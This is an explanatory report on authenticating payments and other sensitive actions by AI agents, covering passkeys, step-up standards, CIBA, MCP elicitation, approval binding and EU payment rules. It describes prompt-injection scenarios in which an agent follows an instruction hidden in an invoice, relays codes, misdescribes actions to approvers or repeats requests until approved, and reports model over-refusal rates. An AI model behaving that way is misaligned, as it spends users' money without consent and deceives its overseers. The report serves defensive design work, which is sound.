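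An authenticator app calculates each code from a secret it shares with the bank and either the time or a counter. There is no message to intercept, but a fraudster can still ask Maria for the code or try to guess it. NIST requires the service to disable the authenticator after at most 100 consecutive failures, so an attacker has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing a six-digit code. A thief with the passwords to 10,000 accounts would get into about one of them, so a bank has good reason to set a lower limit.

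Push prompts used to be a popular improvement on codes. But attackers found that if they sent enough prompts, some people approved one to make the prompts stop. NIST now requires the user to transfer a code between the two devices, for example by typing a number from the chat into the bank's phone app. Choosing the right number from a short list doesn't count, because the user might guess it.

With a passkey, the user has no code to pass on. When Maria registers one, her device creates a private key and gives the bank the matching public key. At each login, the bank sends a random challenge, Maria unlocks the key with a fingerprint or PIN, and the device signs the challenge for the bank's domain name. If she is on a fake site, the domain name is different, so the bank rejects the signature. One passkey can supply both factors, but only if she unlocked it. The response can include a flag showing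 whether she did, and if the flag shows that she did not, the bank should treat the passkey as a single factor.

NIST forbids voice recognition as a biometric, though it might seem natural for an agent that answers the phone. The ban seems right because software can now imitate a customer's voice.

### Codes typed or spoken to the agent

In the bank's first design, Maria typed her code into the chat and the model copied it into a tool call. This leaves the code in the transcript, and it may also end up in logs, summaries and the history passed to other agents. This often does no harm, because a code stops working once it has been used. But if the tool call fails before the bank checks the code, anyone who reads the log in the next few minutes can use it. Exposing passwords and security answers this way is riskier, because they may stay valid for years.

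Typing codes into a chat also gets customers used to sharing them. Many companies tell people never to share a code with anyone, and Maria can't easily follow that advice if the bank's own assistant asks for one.

When a user reads a code aloud on a phone call, people nearby may hear it and the agent may mishear it. Keypad entry helps with both problems. The phone system collects the digits, sends them to the bank's server and passes the agent only the result of the check. The bank also has to pause the recording, since software can recover the digits from the sound of the key presses. In a chat, the user can enter the code on a web page that works the same way.

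Neither the keypad nor the page stops the fraudster from relaying a code. Once he has persuaded Maria to read it out, he can enter it on the keypad himself. The bank could instead have its agent read out a code for the caller to type into the bank's phone app. The code in the transcript would then be useless without the registered phone, but the fraudster could still repeat it to Maria and persuade her to enter it.

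For a chat on the bank's website, the best option is to ask for the passkey in the browser where the chat is running. The fraudster's browser doesn't have Maria's passkey, and a signature made on his fake site would be for the wrong domain name. Sending a link that works in any browser removes much of this protection. The fraudster can forward the link to Maria, who opens the bank's real page, sees the correct address and uses her passkey to authenticate his request.

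### When a personal agent can read the codes

A personal agent creates a different problem, because an attacker doesn't need to deceive the owner. Suppose Maria's agent can read her email and texts, and while she is asleep it follows an instruction hidden in an invoice. It asks the bank for a payment, the bank texts a code, and the agent finds the code and enters it. The bank receives the code it sent to Maria's phone and can't tell that she didn't approve the payment.

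Temoshok and colleagues don't discuss agents, but one of their rules applies here. A code may be sent to the same device the user is logging in on, as long as the device doesn't leak information between the two channels without the user's participation. An agent that copies codes from the inbox to a login page causes such a leak.

Giving an agent access to a password manager can be riskier than giving it access to an inbox. People often store the secret for their authenticator codes next to the password, and some managers also store passkeys, so an agent that can open the manager may have everything it needs to pass the check. NIST accepts synced passkeys for two-factor login, but not at its highest assurance level, which requires a key that no software can copy.

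If Maria's laptop unlocks her passkey by recognizing her face, the agent might request a signature and get one just because she is looking at the screen. NIST requires an explicit action in this case, such as tapping a software or physical button. A software button is not enough if the agent controls the mouse. A fingerprint reader or the button on a separate security key is safer, because the agent can't physically touch either.

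Owners can reduce the risk by keeping codes out of the agent's reach, perhaps by sending them to a phone the agent can't access. The bank can't check that they have done this, which is a good reason for it to prefer passkeys for sensitive actions.

### How the agent pauses and resumes

Suppose Maria logs in with her password in the morning and asks the assistant to send $4,000. The bank could handle the pause like this.

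1. The agent calls `send_payment`. The payments server finds that the login is too weak and refuses, stating the level and maximum age it requires.
2. The bank's server stores the request and gives it a random ID.
3. The agent receives the ID and a message that the payment is waiting for the customer. It tells Maria to confirm her identity, and the bank's page asks for her passkey.
4. Maria unlocks the passkey. Her device sends the signature to the login service, and nothing from this step enters the chat.
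5. The login service checks the signature and records the new verification status.
6. The agent's software learns that the check is complete and calls the tool again with the ID.
7. The payments server repeats all its checks, makes the payment and marks the request as used.

The stored request might look like this while the bank waits:

```
{
  "request_id": "pr-c81e07",
  "customer": "customer-20419",
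  "chat": "chat-5530",
  "action": "send_payment",
  "arguments": {"from": "4471", "payee": "payee-310", "amount": 4000},
  "required_level": 2,
  "max_age_seconds": 300,
  "expires": "10:12",
  "state": "waiting"
}
```

The request is stored outside the conversation because a model that reconstructs the payment from memory could change the payee or the amount. Storing it there also preserves the request if the agent's software restarts or the chat moves to another agent, which needs only the request's ID. The server has to repeat its checks in the last step because the situation may have changed during the pause.

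The three standards divide this work differently.

| | Step-up (RFC 9470) | Backchannel authentication (CIBA) | URL mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the user gives proof | The login service, through a browser | Usually a registered phone | A web page the server links to |
| What identifies the pending exchange | No field for this, the software repeats the call | `auth_req_id` | `requestState` |
| What limits the time | `max_age`, for the age of the login | `expires_in`, for the pending request | An expiry inside `requestState` |
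| Suitable for a phone call? | Not by itself | Yes | Only if the caller can open a link |

### Asking for a stronger login

RFC 9470, the step-up standard by Bertocci and Campbell, covers the refusal and the new login. The payments server's refusal would contain a line like this:

```
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_user_authentication",
  acr_values="level2", max_age="300"
```

`acr_values` lists the acceptable kinds of authentication in order of preference, and `max_age` is the maximum number of seconds allowed since the user last responded to a login prompt. After the user authenticates again, the new token gives the kind of authentication in its `acr` field and the time in `auth_time`.

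If a user can't meet the requirement, perhaps because she has never registered a second factor, the login service should return the error `unmet_authentication_requirements`. If it issued another weak token instead, the payments server would refuse that one too, and an agent could repeat the cycle indefinitely.

Bertocci and Campbell also point out that the software may want to keep the old token. A strong token that expires quickly suits a single payment, but using it for every balance check would lead to constant prompts.

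Login services that already use OpenID Connect need few or no changes to adopt the standard. They can advertise support through a published setting, `acr_values_supported`. Authlete, which sells software for login services, documents the whole exchange in its product guide. But the standard doesn't include a way to store the refused payment, so the bank has to build one.

### Sending the request to the user's phone

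*OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) defines a method, known as CIBA, that avoids the browser by contacting the user on another device. One of its examples is a call center authenticating a caller, who has no browser window in which to log in again.

The agent's software sends the login service a hint about who the user is, such as a phone number or account number. The service immediately returns `auth_req_id`, a long random identifier for the request, and `expires_in`, its lifetime in seconds. It then contacts the user's registered device. After the user authenticates and agrees there, the software requests the tokens at intervals until it receives them, collects them after a notification, or receives them directly from the service, depending on the set-up.

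The request can also include a `binding_message`, a short text such as "W4SCT" that the service shows on the phone. The agent reads the same text to the caller, who can check that the prompt belongs to this call. This helps against stray prompts, but a fraudster who has Maria on another line can read the text to her. The check also relies on the user comparing two texts, which NIST no longer accepts because people approve without looking. The bank could satisfy NIST's guideline by making Maria type the text into the app.

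Anyone who knows Maria's phone number might trigger prompts on her phone. To prevent this, Fernandez and colleagues provide an optional `user_code`, a secret the user must enter before the service sends a prompt. It suits a web form better than an agent, since telling an agent the secret would put it in the transcript. They suggest that software that has already established the user's identity can do without the code.

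The login service decides how to authenticate the user, whatever level the software asked for. The bank must therefore check the `acr` value in the result before it treats the response as two-factor.

Several login products support CIBA. Ping Identity's *Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication* describes the required endpoints in the PingOne service, and Connect2id's server typically opens an app on the user's phone. Curity's *Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) Flow* gives a sample request with a binding message and a requested lifetime of 90 seconds. The binding message is optional in the original standard, but ConnectID (2026), an Australian digital identity network, requires it and uses it to state the purpose of the request.

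### Opening a page the agent cannot read

The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), part of an open standard for connecting agents to tools, gives a tool's server two ways to ask the user for input. In form mode, the user's answers pass through the client, which is the application running the agent. Servers must not use form mode to request passwords, access tokens or payment credentials. In URL mode, the server supplies a link to a web page, and the user's answers go to that page without passing through the client or the model.

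Most of the protection depends on the client, which must show the user the full address, get consent before opening it, and open the page in a way that hides its contents from both the client and the model. On an iPhone, only one of Apple's two built-in browser windows meets this last requirement. An agent that controls the user's whole browser could presumably read the page anyway.

The client returns "accept" when the user agrees to open the link, before she has done anything on the page. Only the server can check whether she finished authenticating, so a developer who mistook "accept" for successful authentication would let through anyone who agreed to open the link.

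The server must also check who opened the page. In the standard's example, Alice starts a request to connect an outside account and tricks Bob into opening her link. Bob completes the login, and the server attaches his account to Alice's. The suggested defense is to compare the user logged in on the page with the user who started the request. This catches Alice, but probably not a thief who has logged in with Maria's password and forwards the link to her, because both are logged in as Maria.

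URL mode also can't replace step-up, because the Model Context Protocol forbids a server from relying on it to authorize users for the server itself. If the bank runs the tool server and finds Maria's login too weak, it should use the step-up error. URL mode fits better when another company runs the tool server, such as a budgeting service whose tools connect to her bank. The link then leads to the bank's own login, and the budgeting service stores the resulting token without showing it to the agent.

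The Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) describes the pause, which changed in July 2026. Before then, the server could send its question while the tool call was still open. Now, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains, the server returns early and asks the client to call again. Its response contains the status `input_required` and a piece of text called `requestState`, which the client includes when it repeats the call.

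Because `requestState` passes through the client, the server must treat it as if an attacker had written it. If it affects authorization, the server has to protect it against changes. `requestState` should also include the user's identity, a short expiry time and a fingerprint of the original request, so that nobody can reuse it for another user or payment.

Support for the July version is still uneven. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, the TypeScript toolkit includes a compatibility layer for older software, and clients still connect in the 2025 manner by default. The Ruby toolkit repeats paused calls automatically once the developer has supplied code to handle the questions, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*. The Agent Client Protocol, a separate standard for connecting agents to applications, has adopted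 both form mode and URL mode. A server can't assume that a client supports URL mode, so clients must declare it with each request. If a client doesn't, the server should refuse the payment rather than ask for the secret in a form.

### Expiry, retries and users who never answer

Several time limits apply during a pause, and a developer can easily confuse them. Under the US guidelines, a texted code is valid for at most ten minutes. The stored payment request has its own expiry, and Maria's proof stays fresh for five minutes after she gives it. If she authenticates at 10:05 and the agent resumes at 10:11, the server should refuse again because her proof is too old, even though the payment request hasn't expired.

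If Maria never answers, the payment must not run. The server deletes the stored request when it expires, and the agent tells her that it sent no money. The server can't rely on the agent to delete the request, because the client may never come back.

CIBA has a separate error for each outcome, which lets the agent respond sensibly.

| Error | Meaning | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| `authorization_pending` | The user hasn't finished | Keep waiting |
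| `slow_down` | The software is asking too often | Wait at least five seconds longer between requests |
| `expired_token` | The time ran out | Ask the user whether to start again |
| `access_denied` | The user refused | Stop |

URL mode similarly distinguishes a user who declines from one who cancels, for instance by closing the window. The agent can reasonably ask again after a cancellation, since the page may have failed to load. If Maria declines, asking again is a poor response because she may never have requested the payment.

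Agents tend to retry when a tool call fails, and each retry could send another prompt to Maria's phone, which could wear her down even without an attacker. Temoshok and colleagues recommend limiting the number of prompts sent since the last successful login and forbid services from resetting the count of wrong guesses when they issue a new code. The bank has to enforce both limits in software.

Retries can also cause a double payment. If the connection drops just after the server sends the $4,000, the agent receives no confirmation and may call the tool again. The Model Context Protocol warns that an expiry time doesn't prevent this. CIBA's identifier stops working once the software has exchanged it for a token, but the software could still use that token for two payments. The payments server therefore needs its own record of which requests it has completed.

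### When the user has lost the second factor

If Maria loses her phone, she also loses her passkey and her texts. The easiest solution is to log in with a spare security key she registered earlier, then register a new phone. NIST encourages users to register at least two separate means of authentication. To add an authenticator for two-factor login, she must use two factors if her account has them, and the service must notify her of the change through a separate channel.

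The bank's agent can safely block Maria's lost phone with very little proof from her. NIST asks for only one factor to report a loss, and lets a service rely on checking a contact address. Blocking a phone by mistake is a nuisance, but leaving a stolen one active can cost Maria her savings. Replacing the phone is much riskier and needs far stronger proof, though the Clorox help desk allegedly treated such replacements as routine.

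If Maria has no spare, she has to go through account recovery. For accounts with two-factor login, Temoshok and colleagues accept three routes:

- two recovery codes obtained by different methods, such as one she saved when she opened the account and one the service sends to an address on file
- one recovery code plus a remaining authenticator, such as her password
- a repeat of the identity check from when she opened the account, if there was one

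Maria can also name a friend in advance who can receive a recovery code for her. Codes last ten minutes if sent by text, 24 hours if sent by email, and 21 days if sent by post within the contiguous United States. By this standard, the single code that Instagram's tool sent would not have been enough to recover an account with 2FA, even if it had gone to the right address.

Recovery can also undo the advantage of a passkey when the owner has a personal agent. An agent with Maria's password and access to her inbox could follow the second route by requesting a recovery code by email, entering it with the password and registering a new authenticator, without her fingerprint. She can prevent this by using a recovery email address the agent can't access and keeping her saved code on paper.

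The bank can help by making account recovery slow and visible. NIST requires a service to notify the user of every recovery. If the only notification address on file is the one that received the recovery code, the service must also send a letter, which an agent with access to the user's email cannot read or delete.

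## What must an approval cover to count as a second factor?

An ordinary passkey login proves that Maria is present, but her device signs a random challenge that isn't tied to any particular payment. The login therefore doesn't prove that she approved a payment made by her personal agent, which already works under her login and may have misread her request or followed an instruction hidden in an invoice.

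Many agents ask for approval before they act. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, cite a survey that found some form of this in 15 of 21 production agent systems. They argue that an approval counts as a second factor only if an attacker who controls the agent cannot produce it and it names exactly the action that runs.

Familiar kinds of approval often fail one of these conditions. If Maria types "yes" in a chat that her agent can also write to, the agent could supply the "yes" itself. A one-time code sent to a phone the agent can't read is better, but the code works for whatever payment the agent submits with it. Approval binding fixes this by making her approval valid only for the exact action and arguments that will run. European payment rules already require a code to be linked to the amount and payee, but agents also send emails and delete files, where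 other arguments matter just as much.

### Seven properties of a good approval

Kodathala and colleagues split the two conditions into seven properties. The last column gives an example of what could happen to Maria without each one.

| Property | What it requires | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent independence | The agent can't read, forge or give the approval, or control what the user sees | The agent approves its own payment |
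| Effect binding | The user signs for one complete action, and only that action runs | Her approval for the builder pays someone else |
| Single use | The approval expires and allows at most one run | The builder gets $4,000 twice |
| Trusted display | Trusted software describes the action from the tool call itself, and different actions look different | She approves a payment that the agent described falsely |
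| Verifiable record | Anyone with the user's public key can check what her device signed | She and the bank can't settle whether she approved it |
| Limited standing permissions | A permission for future actions fixes every argument except those the user lets vary within limits | A permission to pay the builder covers a stranger too |
| Resistance to repeated requests | The agent can't get approval just by asking again and again | She gives in on the tenth request |

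Agent independence depends on where a factor is kept and who can use it. A passkey is something Maria has, but it may not be independent of her agent if it is stored on a computer the agent controls. An approval with all seven properties can still do harm, because an owner may knowingly approve a bad payment.

### A gateway between the agent and the bank

Kodathala and colleagues designed Agent Step-Up to test these ideas. It puts a gate on a separate machine, the gateway, which holds the credentials for sending money or email. The agent has only a token for making requests to the gateway. A payment that needs approval goes through these steps.

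1. The agent sends the gateway a tool call, with an explanation if it wants to add one.
2. The gateway rewrites the call in a standard form and computes its digest, a fingerprint of fixed length that changes if any part of the call changes. The agent's explanation is not part of the digest.
3. The gateway stores the call and gives the agent only an ID for the pending approval.
4. Maria opens a page that the gateway sends straight to her phone. The page shows a card, which is a description that ordinary software makes from the stored call.
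5. She unlocks her passkey, and her phone signs a challenge computed from the digest, the approval's ID and a random number.
6. The gateway checks the signature. When the agent comes back with the ID, the gateway marks the approval as used and runs the stored call.

Any ordinary passkey can do this, because the service chooses the challenge that the passkey signs. The gateway computes this challenge from the action, so the same signature that proves Maria's presence also covers the payment. The gateway's work takes a few milliseconds, far less than the time she needs to read the card.

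The standard form is necessary because software can write the same call in many ways. Two programs might put the amount and the payee in a different order, or one might write 4000.00 and the other 4000. Without a standard form, these harmless differences would change the digest, and the gateway would refuse a payment that Maria had approved. *Faramesh* (2026), another design for controlling agents, also converts equivalent actions into one representation, whichever toolkit or protocol they come from.

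If a tool's developer has listed its arguments, Agent Step-Up's gateway also refuses any call that contains others. It allows at most one amount and one currency per call, so Maria knows which figure she is approving. A tool without such a list always needs approval, and the card carries a warning.

None of this helps if Maria's agent can make the payment through a browser where she is already logged in. Either the agent must have no access to that browser session, or the bank must run the gateway for payments.

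### One changed argument

Suppose Maria asks her agent to pay a $4,000 invoice from her builder, whom the bank has stored as `payee-310`. The core of the call in standard form might be:

```
{"amount":4000,"currency":"USD","from":"4471",
 "payee":"payee-310","tool":"send_payment"}
```

The gateway's full record also includes the user, the agent, the session and an expiry time. Suppose the digest begins `8c41f0`, and Maria reads the card and approves. The table shows what happens if the agent then makes various calls under that approval. The digests are invented, and each row after the first assumes the approval is still unused unless otherwise noted.

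| What the agent submits | Digest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only the approval's ID | Stored as `8c41f0` | The stored payment runs |
| The same payment, with the arguments in another order | `8c41f0` | The stored payment runs |
| $4,000 to `payee-731` | `e97a25` | Refused |
| $4,001 to `payee-310` | `1d06b3` | Refused |
| The original payment, after it has already run | `8c41f0` | No second payment, because the approval is used up |

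The refusal doesn't depend on why the argument changed. A compromised agent that swaps the payee gets the same error as one that mistakenly changes the amount by a dollar. If Maria wants to pay $4,001, the agent must make a new request and she must approve it.

Some agent toolkits let the user edit the arguments before approving. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes this option in LangChain. Editing is compatible with binding as long as the gateway computes a new digest after the edit and Maria signs the new digest.

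A digest covers only the text of the call, though. If someone changes the bank account stored under `payee-310` after Maria approves, the digest stays the same and the money goes to the new account. The bank could put the account number itself in the call, or check just before paying that the payee's record hasn't changed. Lecture slides from UT Austin include a similar check, in which software verifies that nothing has changed between the approval and the action.

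The agent can also keep working on other tasks while it waits for an approval. To allow this, *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes saving the complete call in the same way and resuming from the saved copy. Maria's agent could draft an email to the builder while the payment awaits her approval.

### What the card has to show

Binding guarantees that the payment Maria signed is the payment that runs, but not that she knew what she was signing. If the agent writes the description she reads, it can label a payment to a stranger "the builder's invoice", and her passkey will sign the payment to the stranger.

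Agent Step-Up therefore builds the card from the stored call. The title lists every recipient, and a warning appears if Maria has never dealt with one of them. The card shows invisible characters and keeps argument names chosen by the agent separate from the gateway's own labels. Any explanation from the agent appears in a separate box, closed at first, with a label stating that the explanation may be false.

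An accurate card can still be useless if the user doesn't recognize what it refers to. "Pay `payee-310`" matches the call exactly, but Maria doesn't know that `payee-310` is her builder. The bank would have to show the name on the receiving account and perhaps the last digits of its number, and take both from its own records.

Maria can also tick a box marked "allow similar" to create a standing permission, for instance to let her agent pay the builder's later invoices. The gateway sets the limits, which are part of the challenge she signs. The amount can vary up to a cap and the text of a note can change, but the payee and account must stay the same. The permission also has an expiry time and limits on the number of uses and the total amount.

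### Tests of binding and display

In their tests, Kodathala and colleagues used language models and programs that imitate people with assumed error rates, instead of human subjects. The results show how the designs differ when the approver behaves in a given way, but they can't show how often a real person would notice a false request.

In scripted tests, a compromised agent tried to change an action after approval or to reuse an old approval. It succeeded every time when the approval covered only the session, but never with Agent Step-Up, which binds each approval to one action. This is unsurprising, since an approval for one action can't authorize another.

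To test the display, Kodathala and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, to make 609 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task. The agent requested the attacker's action but described it as the user's. When the approver saw only this description, the attacker's action ran in 54% of pairs. The rate was the same with a one-time code, because the code doesn't show what it approves. With the card, the attacker's action ran in 3% of pairs, and in all of these the policy allowed the action, such as fetching a web page, without requiring approval. In the banking tasks alone, the card reduced the rate from 67% to zero.

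The 3% is a best case, however, because the approver was a program that knew which call the user's task required and compared the whole card with it, which no person does. For another program, which believed the agent's explanation whenever it was on the screen, the card made no difference, and the attacks still succeeded in 54% of pairs. When Kodathala and colleagues removed the explanation from the card, that rate fell to 5%. If Maria were careful half the time and trusting the other half, false descriptions would succeed in more than a quarter of cases. For payments, it seems safest to leave the agent's explanation off the card, since she already knows why she wanted to pay her builder.

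How much of the action the card shows also matters. In a test with a simulated approver that sometimes overlooked differences and an agent that described its actions honestly, 20% of attacks got through when the card showed only the payee and amount, compared with 6% for the full card. An email to the right person can still contain the wrong text or also go to someone else.

### Language models as approvers

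Some agents already send approval requests to a language model instead of a person. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models from nine companies as approvers. Each model read the user's original request and then judged 23 harmful actions and 11 harmless ones, either from the agent's description or from the card.

The models refused 30% of the harmful actions when they judged from the agent's description and 98% when they judged from the card. Every model did better with the card. In one test, the description left out something the action did that the user hadn't asked for. All 15 models approved the action from the description and refused it from the card. The table shows five of the models.

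| Model | Harmful actions refused, description | Harmful actions refused, card | Harmless actions refused, card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 52% | 100% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 39% | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 37% | 100% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30% | 100% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13% | 90% | 0% |

This partly answers the worry that the same text can mislead both an agent and the model that checks it. The best current models checked poorly when they read the agent's account, but even a small, cheap model checked well when it read a description the agent hadn't written. The models also had the user's request exactly as typed. A company that let the agent summarize the request for the checker would lose much of this benefit.

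The models refused none of the harmless actions when they saw only the description, but refused 16% when they saw the card. Most of these refusals came from placeholder text that Kodathala and colleagues had put in the tests to avoid using real emails or reports. The card showed the placeholder and the description didn't, so a model could reasonably object that the agent was about to send a placeholder instead of the report. The models gave this reason in 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those 88, the refusal rate would have been about 2%. The placeholders explain little of the improvement on harmful actions. If every refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss, the models would still have caught 92% of the harmful actions.

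The difference between 16% and 2% matters in practice because harmful requests are rare. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, a model that refuses 16% of harmless requests would block about 160 of them for every harmful request it receives, while a model that refuses 2% would block about 20. Models would probably refuse fewer ordinary requests than this, since Kodathala and colleagues designed the 11 harmless tests to look a little suspicious.

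None of these models behaved like the simulated approver that trusted the agent's explanation. Removing the explanation from the card changed at most 2 of 34 decisions for any model. Explanations may sway people more or less than they sway these models.

A model's approval is evidence that the payment matches Maria's request, but it gives no new proof that she made the request. It therefore doesn't count as a second factor, however accurate the model is. A model seems useful for screening out bad requests before they reach her phone, with her passkey still required for the sensitive ones.

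### Does a second device help?

Kodathala and colleagues compared the full design with a simpler one that uses no phone or signature, in which trusted software shows the same card on the computer running the agent. The second device made no measurable difference. The two designs gave the same result in 137 of 140 combinations of scripted attack and approver, and in every AgentDojo comparison.

The three exceptions came from standing permissions, which only the full design offered. These permissions helped an approver who read the card but sometimes missed a changed recipient, because the gateway enforced the limits and caught violations the approver would have missed. Attacks on this approver fell from 20% to zero. But attacks on an approver who often approved without reading rose from 30% to 70%, because carelessly approving one standing permission also approved everything done under it.

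The tests could hardly have shown a benefit from the phone, because no simulated attacker took over the computer's screen. A personal agent that controls the mouse might click the confirm button itself, and malware on the computer could change the card. Kodathala and colleagues think the phone is worth using when the agent's computer may be compromised or when someone may later have to prove to another party that the approval was given. Both conditions apply to bank payments.

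### Repeated requests and actions nobody asks about

Without request limits, an agent that kept asking always got the simulated approver to approve a harmful action. Agent Step-Up's usual settings allow one pending request per session and six calls a minute, and lock the agent out after three refusals. With limits, repeated requests still succeeded 45–60% of the time, depending on the settings.

The limits help little. If an approver wrongly accepts 1 harmful request in 5, an agent that gets three tries has about a 49% chance of success (1 − 0.8³). Locking the agent out after one refusal would cut this to 20%, but Maria would have to unlock her agent every time she changed her mind about a payment.

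Another option is to ask for approval less often. Kodathala and colleagues simulated a user who becomes more likely to approve with each prompt. An attack succeeded in 35% of sessions when the gateway prompted the user about everything, 62% when it never prompted, and 31% when it prompted only about amounts and new payees. Most of the 31% came from actions that the policy let through without a prompt. These figures depend on how quickly people are assumed to tire, and the ranking of the three policies changed under other assumptions.

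An approval can't protect Maria from an action that the gateway allows without one. For example, a policy might let small payments through one at a time even though they add up. Agent Step-Up counts them together and, by default, requires a new approval once a user exceeds five actions or $200 in total within ten minutes. No standing permission can replace that approval.

The policy's rules for when to require approval also shouldn't rely on the agent's claims. In one test, the agent changed its stored memory without approval by claiming that the user had requested the change. Amazon Web Services similarly advises developers who use models to rate a request's risk to base the final decision on fixed rules, because those models may have read the same untrusted content as the agent.

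### What the formal proof covers

Kodathala and colleagues also analyzed the protocol with Tamarin, a program that proves statements about security protocols or finds attacks that refute them. In their model, an attacker makes every tool call, sees everything the gateway returns and can send it any message. They checked 53 statements about Agent Step-Up and several weaker designs, and Tamarin proved or refuted each one as they had expected.

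The main results depend on up to three assumptions:

- **Reading:** the user decides from the card's own fields and not from the agent's explanation.
- **Registration:** only the owner can register the first passkey for an account.
- **Honest page:** the page that requests the signature shows the same action that the passkey is about to sign.

The honest page is necessary because a phone signs the challenge without displaying it. Maria sees only what the page shows her.

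| What Tamarin proved | Assumptions needed |
|---|---|
| An action runs under an approval only if the user approved that action | All three |
| An action runs under an approval only if the user's device signed its digest | Registration |
| Each approval leads to at most one run | None |
| If an outsider accepts the record, the user's device really signed that digest | Registration |
| Actions under a standing permission stay within the limits the user approved | All three |

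Tamarin found an attack whenever Kodathala and colleagues dropped any one of the proof's assumptions. The assumption about registration is the easiest to guarantee, because the gateway can require a one-time link that reaches the owner by another route. The assumption that Maria reads the card is the hardest, because it depends on her behavior rather than on the software, and the proof doesn't show that she will read it.

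The record has the same limitation. Her signature can show a bank that her device signed for $4,000 to the builder, but the bank has to trust that the page showed her those details. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an individual draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, proposes a common format for such records. It distinguishes them from existing tokens that identify a program or help verify the computer it runs on, because those tokens don't show that a person approved an action.

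Tamarin checked a model of the protocol, not the Python code, which has its own tests. The model also leaves out any free text that a standing permission lets the agent vary, such as the note on a payment.

### Microsoft's design and its closest relatives

In an audit of ten agent toolkits, Kodathala and colleagues found that the built-in approval step often doesn't guarantee that the approved action is the one that runs, rarely limits repeated requests and never leaves a record that an outsider could verify.

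Microsoft has a much stronger design, called ADR 0030, which ties each approval to one action. It belongs to a set of open-source tools that check an agent's actions before they run. *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) presented those tools in April and already included approvals that need several people to agree. Microsoft adopted the more detailed ADR 0030 in June.

Like Agent Step-Up, Microsoft's design computes a digest of the whole action, rejects a changed action, and uses up the approval when the action runs. If a check fails or can't finish, the action doesn't run. A language model's assessment can't replace a human approval. Kodathala and colleagues ran their attacks against Microsoft's code and found it the strongest of the outside designs they tested.

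Microsoft's code writes some decimal numbers differently from the standard it follows, so three of five sample numbers would have produced a different digest in a program written in another language. The mismatch would cause a valid approval to be refused, not a false one to be accepted. A bank could avoid the problem by storing amounts as whole numbers of cents.

Two other designs are closer to Agent Step-Up because the user signs. In *SUDP* (2026), the user signs a grant for one operation, and a separate program called a custodian holds the passwords and performs the operation, so the agent never has anything it could reuse. In *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), the owner signs a general list of what the agent may do, with some actions marked as needing fresh approval. The owner's passkey signs the details of each of those actions individually, on a phone if necessary, even when the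 agent runs in a distant data center.

| | Agent Step-Up | Microsoft | SUDP | Agent Authenticator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval tied to one exact action | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| User's signature on the action | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Approval outside the agent's machine | Yes, on a phone | Left to the application | Yes | Yes, if the owner uses another device |
| Description made from the call | Yes | Left to the application | Not covered | Yes |
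| Has anyone tested it? | Yes | Yes | No | No, it has not been built |

A company that adopts Microsoft's design therefore gets reliable binding, but must build its own card and decide where the user sees it. It must also limit repeated requests, because Microsoft's code allowed 50 pending approvals in the test. It is unknown whether people would read the card carefully in any of the four designs, and Ganesan lists user studies of this as future work.

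## How are payments made by agents authenticated?

Since September 2019, European law has required customers to use two factors to approve online payments, with each approval tied to a particular amount and payee. An agent's purchase can meet this rule if the customer is there to approve it. The rule is harder to meet when the agent buys something while she is asleep, because the agent may choose the shop and the price hours after she last proved who she is. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) tries to solve this by letting users sign spending limits in advance.

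### The European rule on amount and payee

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires strong customer authentication when a customer starts an electronic payment. For online payments, Delegated Regulation 2018/389 adds that the provider must show the customer the amount and the payee. The authentication then produces a code that is valid only for that amount and payee. The code can be a digital signature, so a passkey can produce it if the signature covers the payment's details.

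The rule covers only the amount and the payee, though. If Maria approves a $90 payment to a shop for running shoes that her agent found, the same code would also authorize a $90 payment to that shop for shoes in the wrong size.

The regulation lets providers skip strong authentication for some payments. These exemptions matter most for an agent:

| Exemption | Main conditions | Use for a shopping agent |
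|---|---|---|
| Small online payments | At most €30 each, and no more than €100 or five payments in total since the last strong authentication | A few cheap purchases |
| Recurring payments | Same amount and same payee, with strong authentication at the start | Subscriptions |
| Trusted payees | The customer put the payee on a list, using strong authentication | Repeat orders from one shop |
| Low-risk payments | At most €500, depending on the provider's fraud rate, and nothing unusual about the payment | Uncertain |

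The EU's planned new rules keep several exemptions, including those for small payments, trusted payees and low risk, according to the lawyers Zammit and Savona. The low-risk exemption may be hard for agents to use because they behave unlike people. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) quotes Lev Brodsky of the payments company FinteqHub, who points out that a purchase at 3 a.m. from a cloud server looks suspicious to an anti-fraud system but is routine for an agent.

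### Why purchases in the user's absence fit badly

In a merchant-initiated transaction, the merchant starts the payment under an agreement the customer has already authenticated. A gym, for example, can charge a member's card every month without asking her to authenticate each time. Treating an agent's purchases the same way would be convenient.

Berryman (2026), in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, argues that purchases made by agents don't qualify as merchant-initiated transactions (MITs) under the planned EU rules. If Maria tells her agent to buy something, she triggers the payment, not the shop. The rules also require an agreement with the merchant, but she usually gives her permission to the agent. And they waive authentication only for payments "without any interaction or involvement of the payer". The agreement requirement seems the hardest to get around. Someone could argue that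 Maria isn't involved in a purchase her agent makes weeks after a vague instruction, but she still has no agreement with the shop.

She could instead give one shop a standing permission to charge her. Setting this up requires strong authentication if she does it remotely and her payment provider is involved. The law firm Ashurst agrees that authentication is necessary both when an agent starts a payment and when it sets up such a permission. A standing permission would suit a weekly grocery order, but not an agent looking for the cheapest shoes at any shop.

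3-D Secure, the card industry's protocol for authenticating online purchases, lets the requesting company mark a payment as "Other payment". Berryman notes that this label records only what the company says the payment is, which has no bearing on the legal test.

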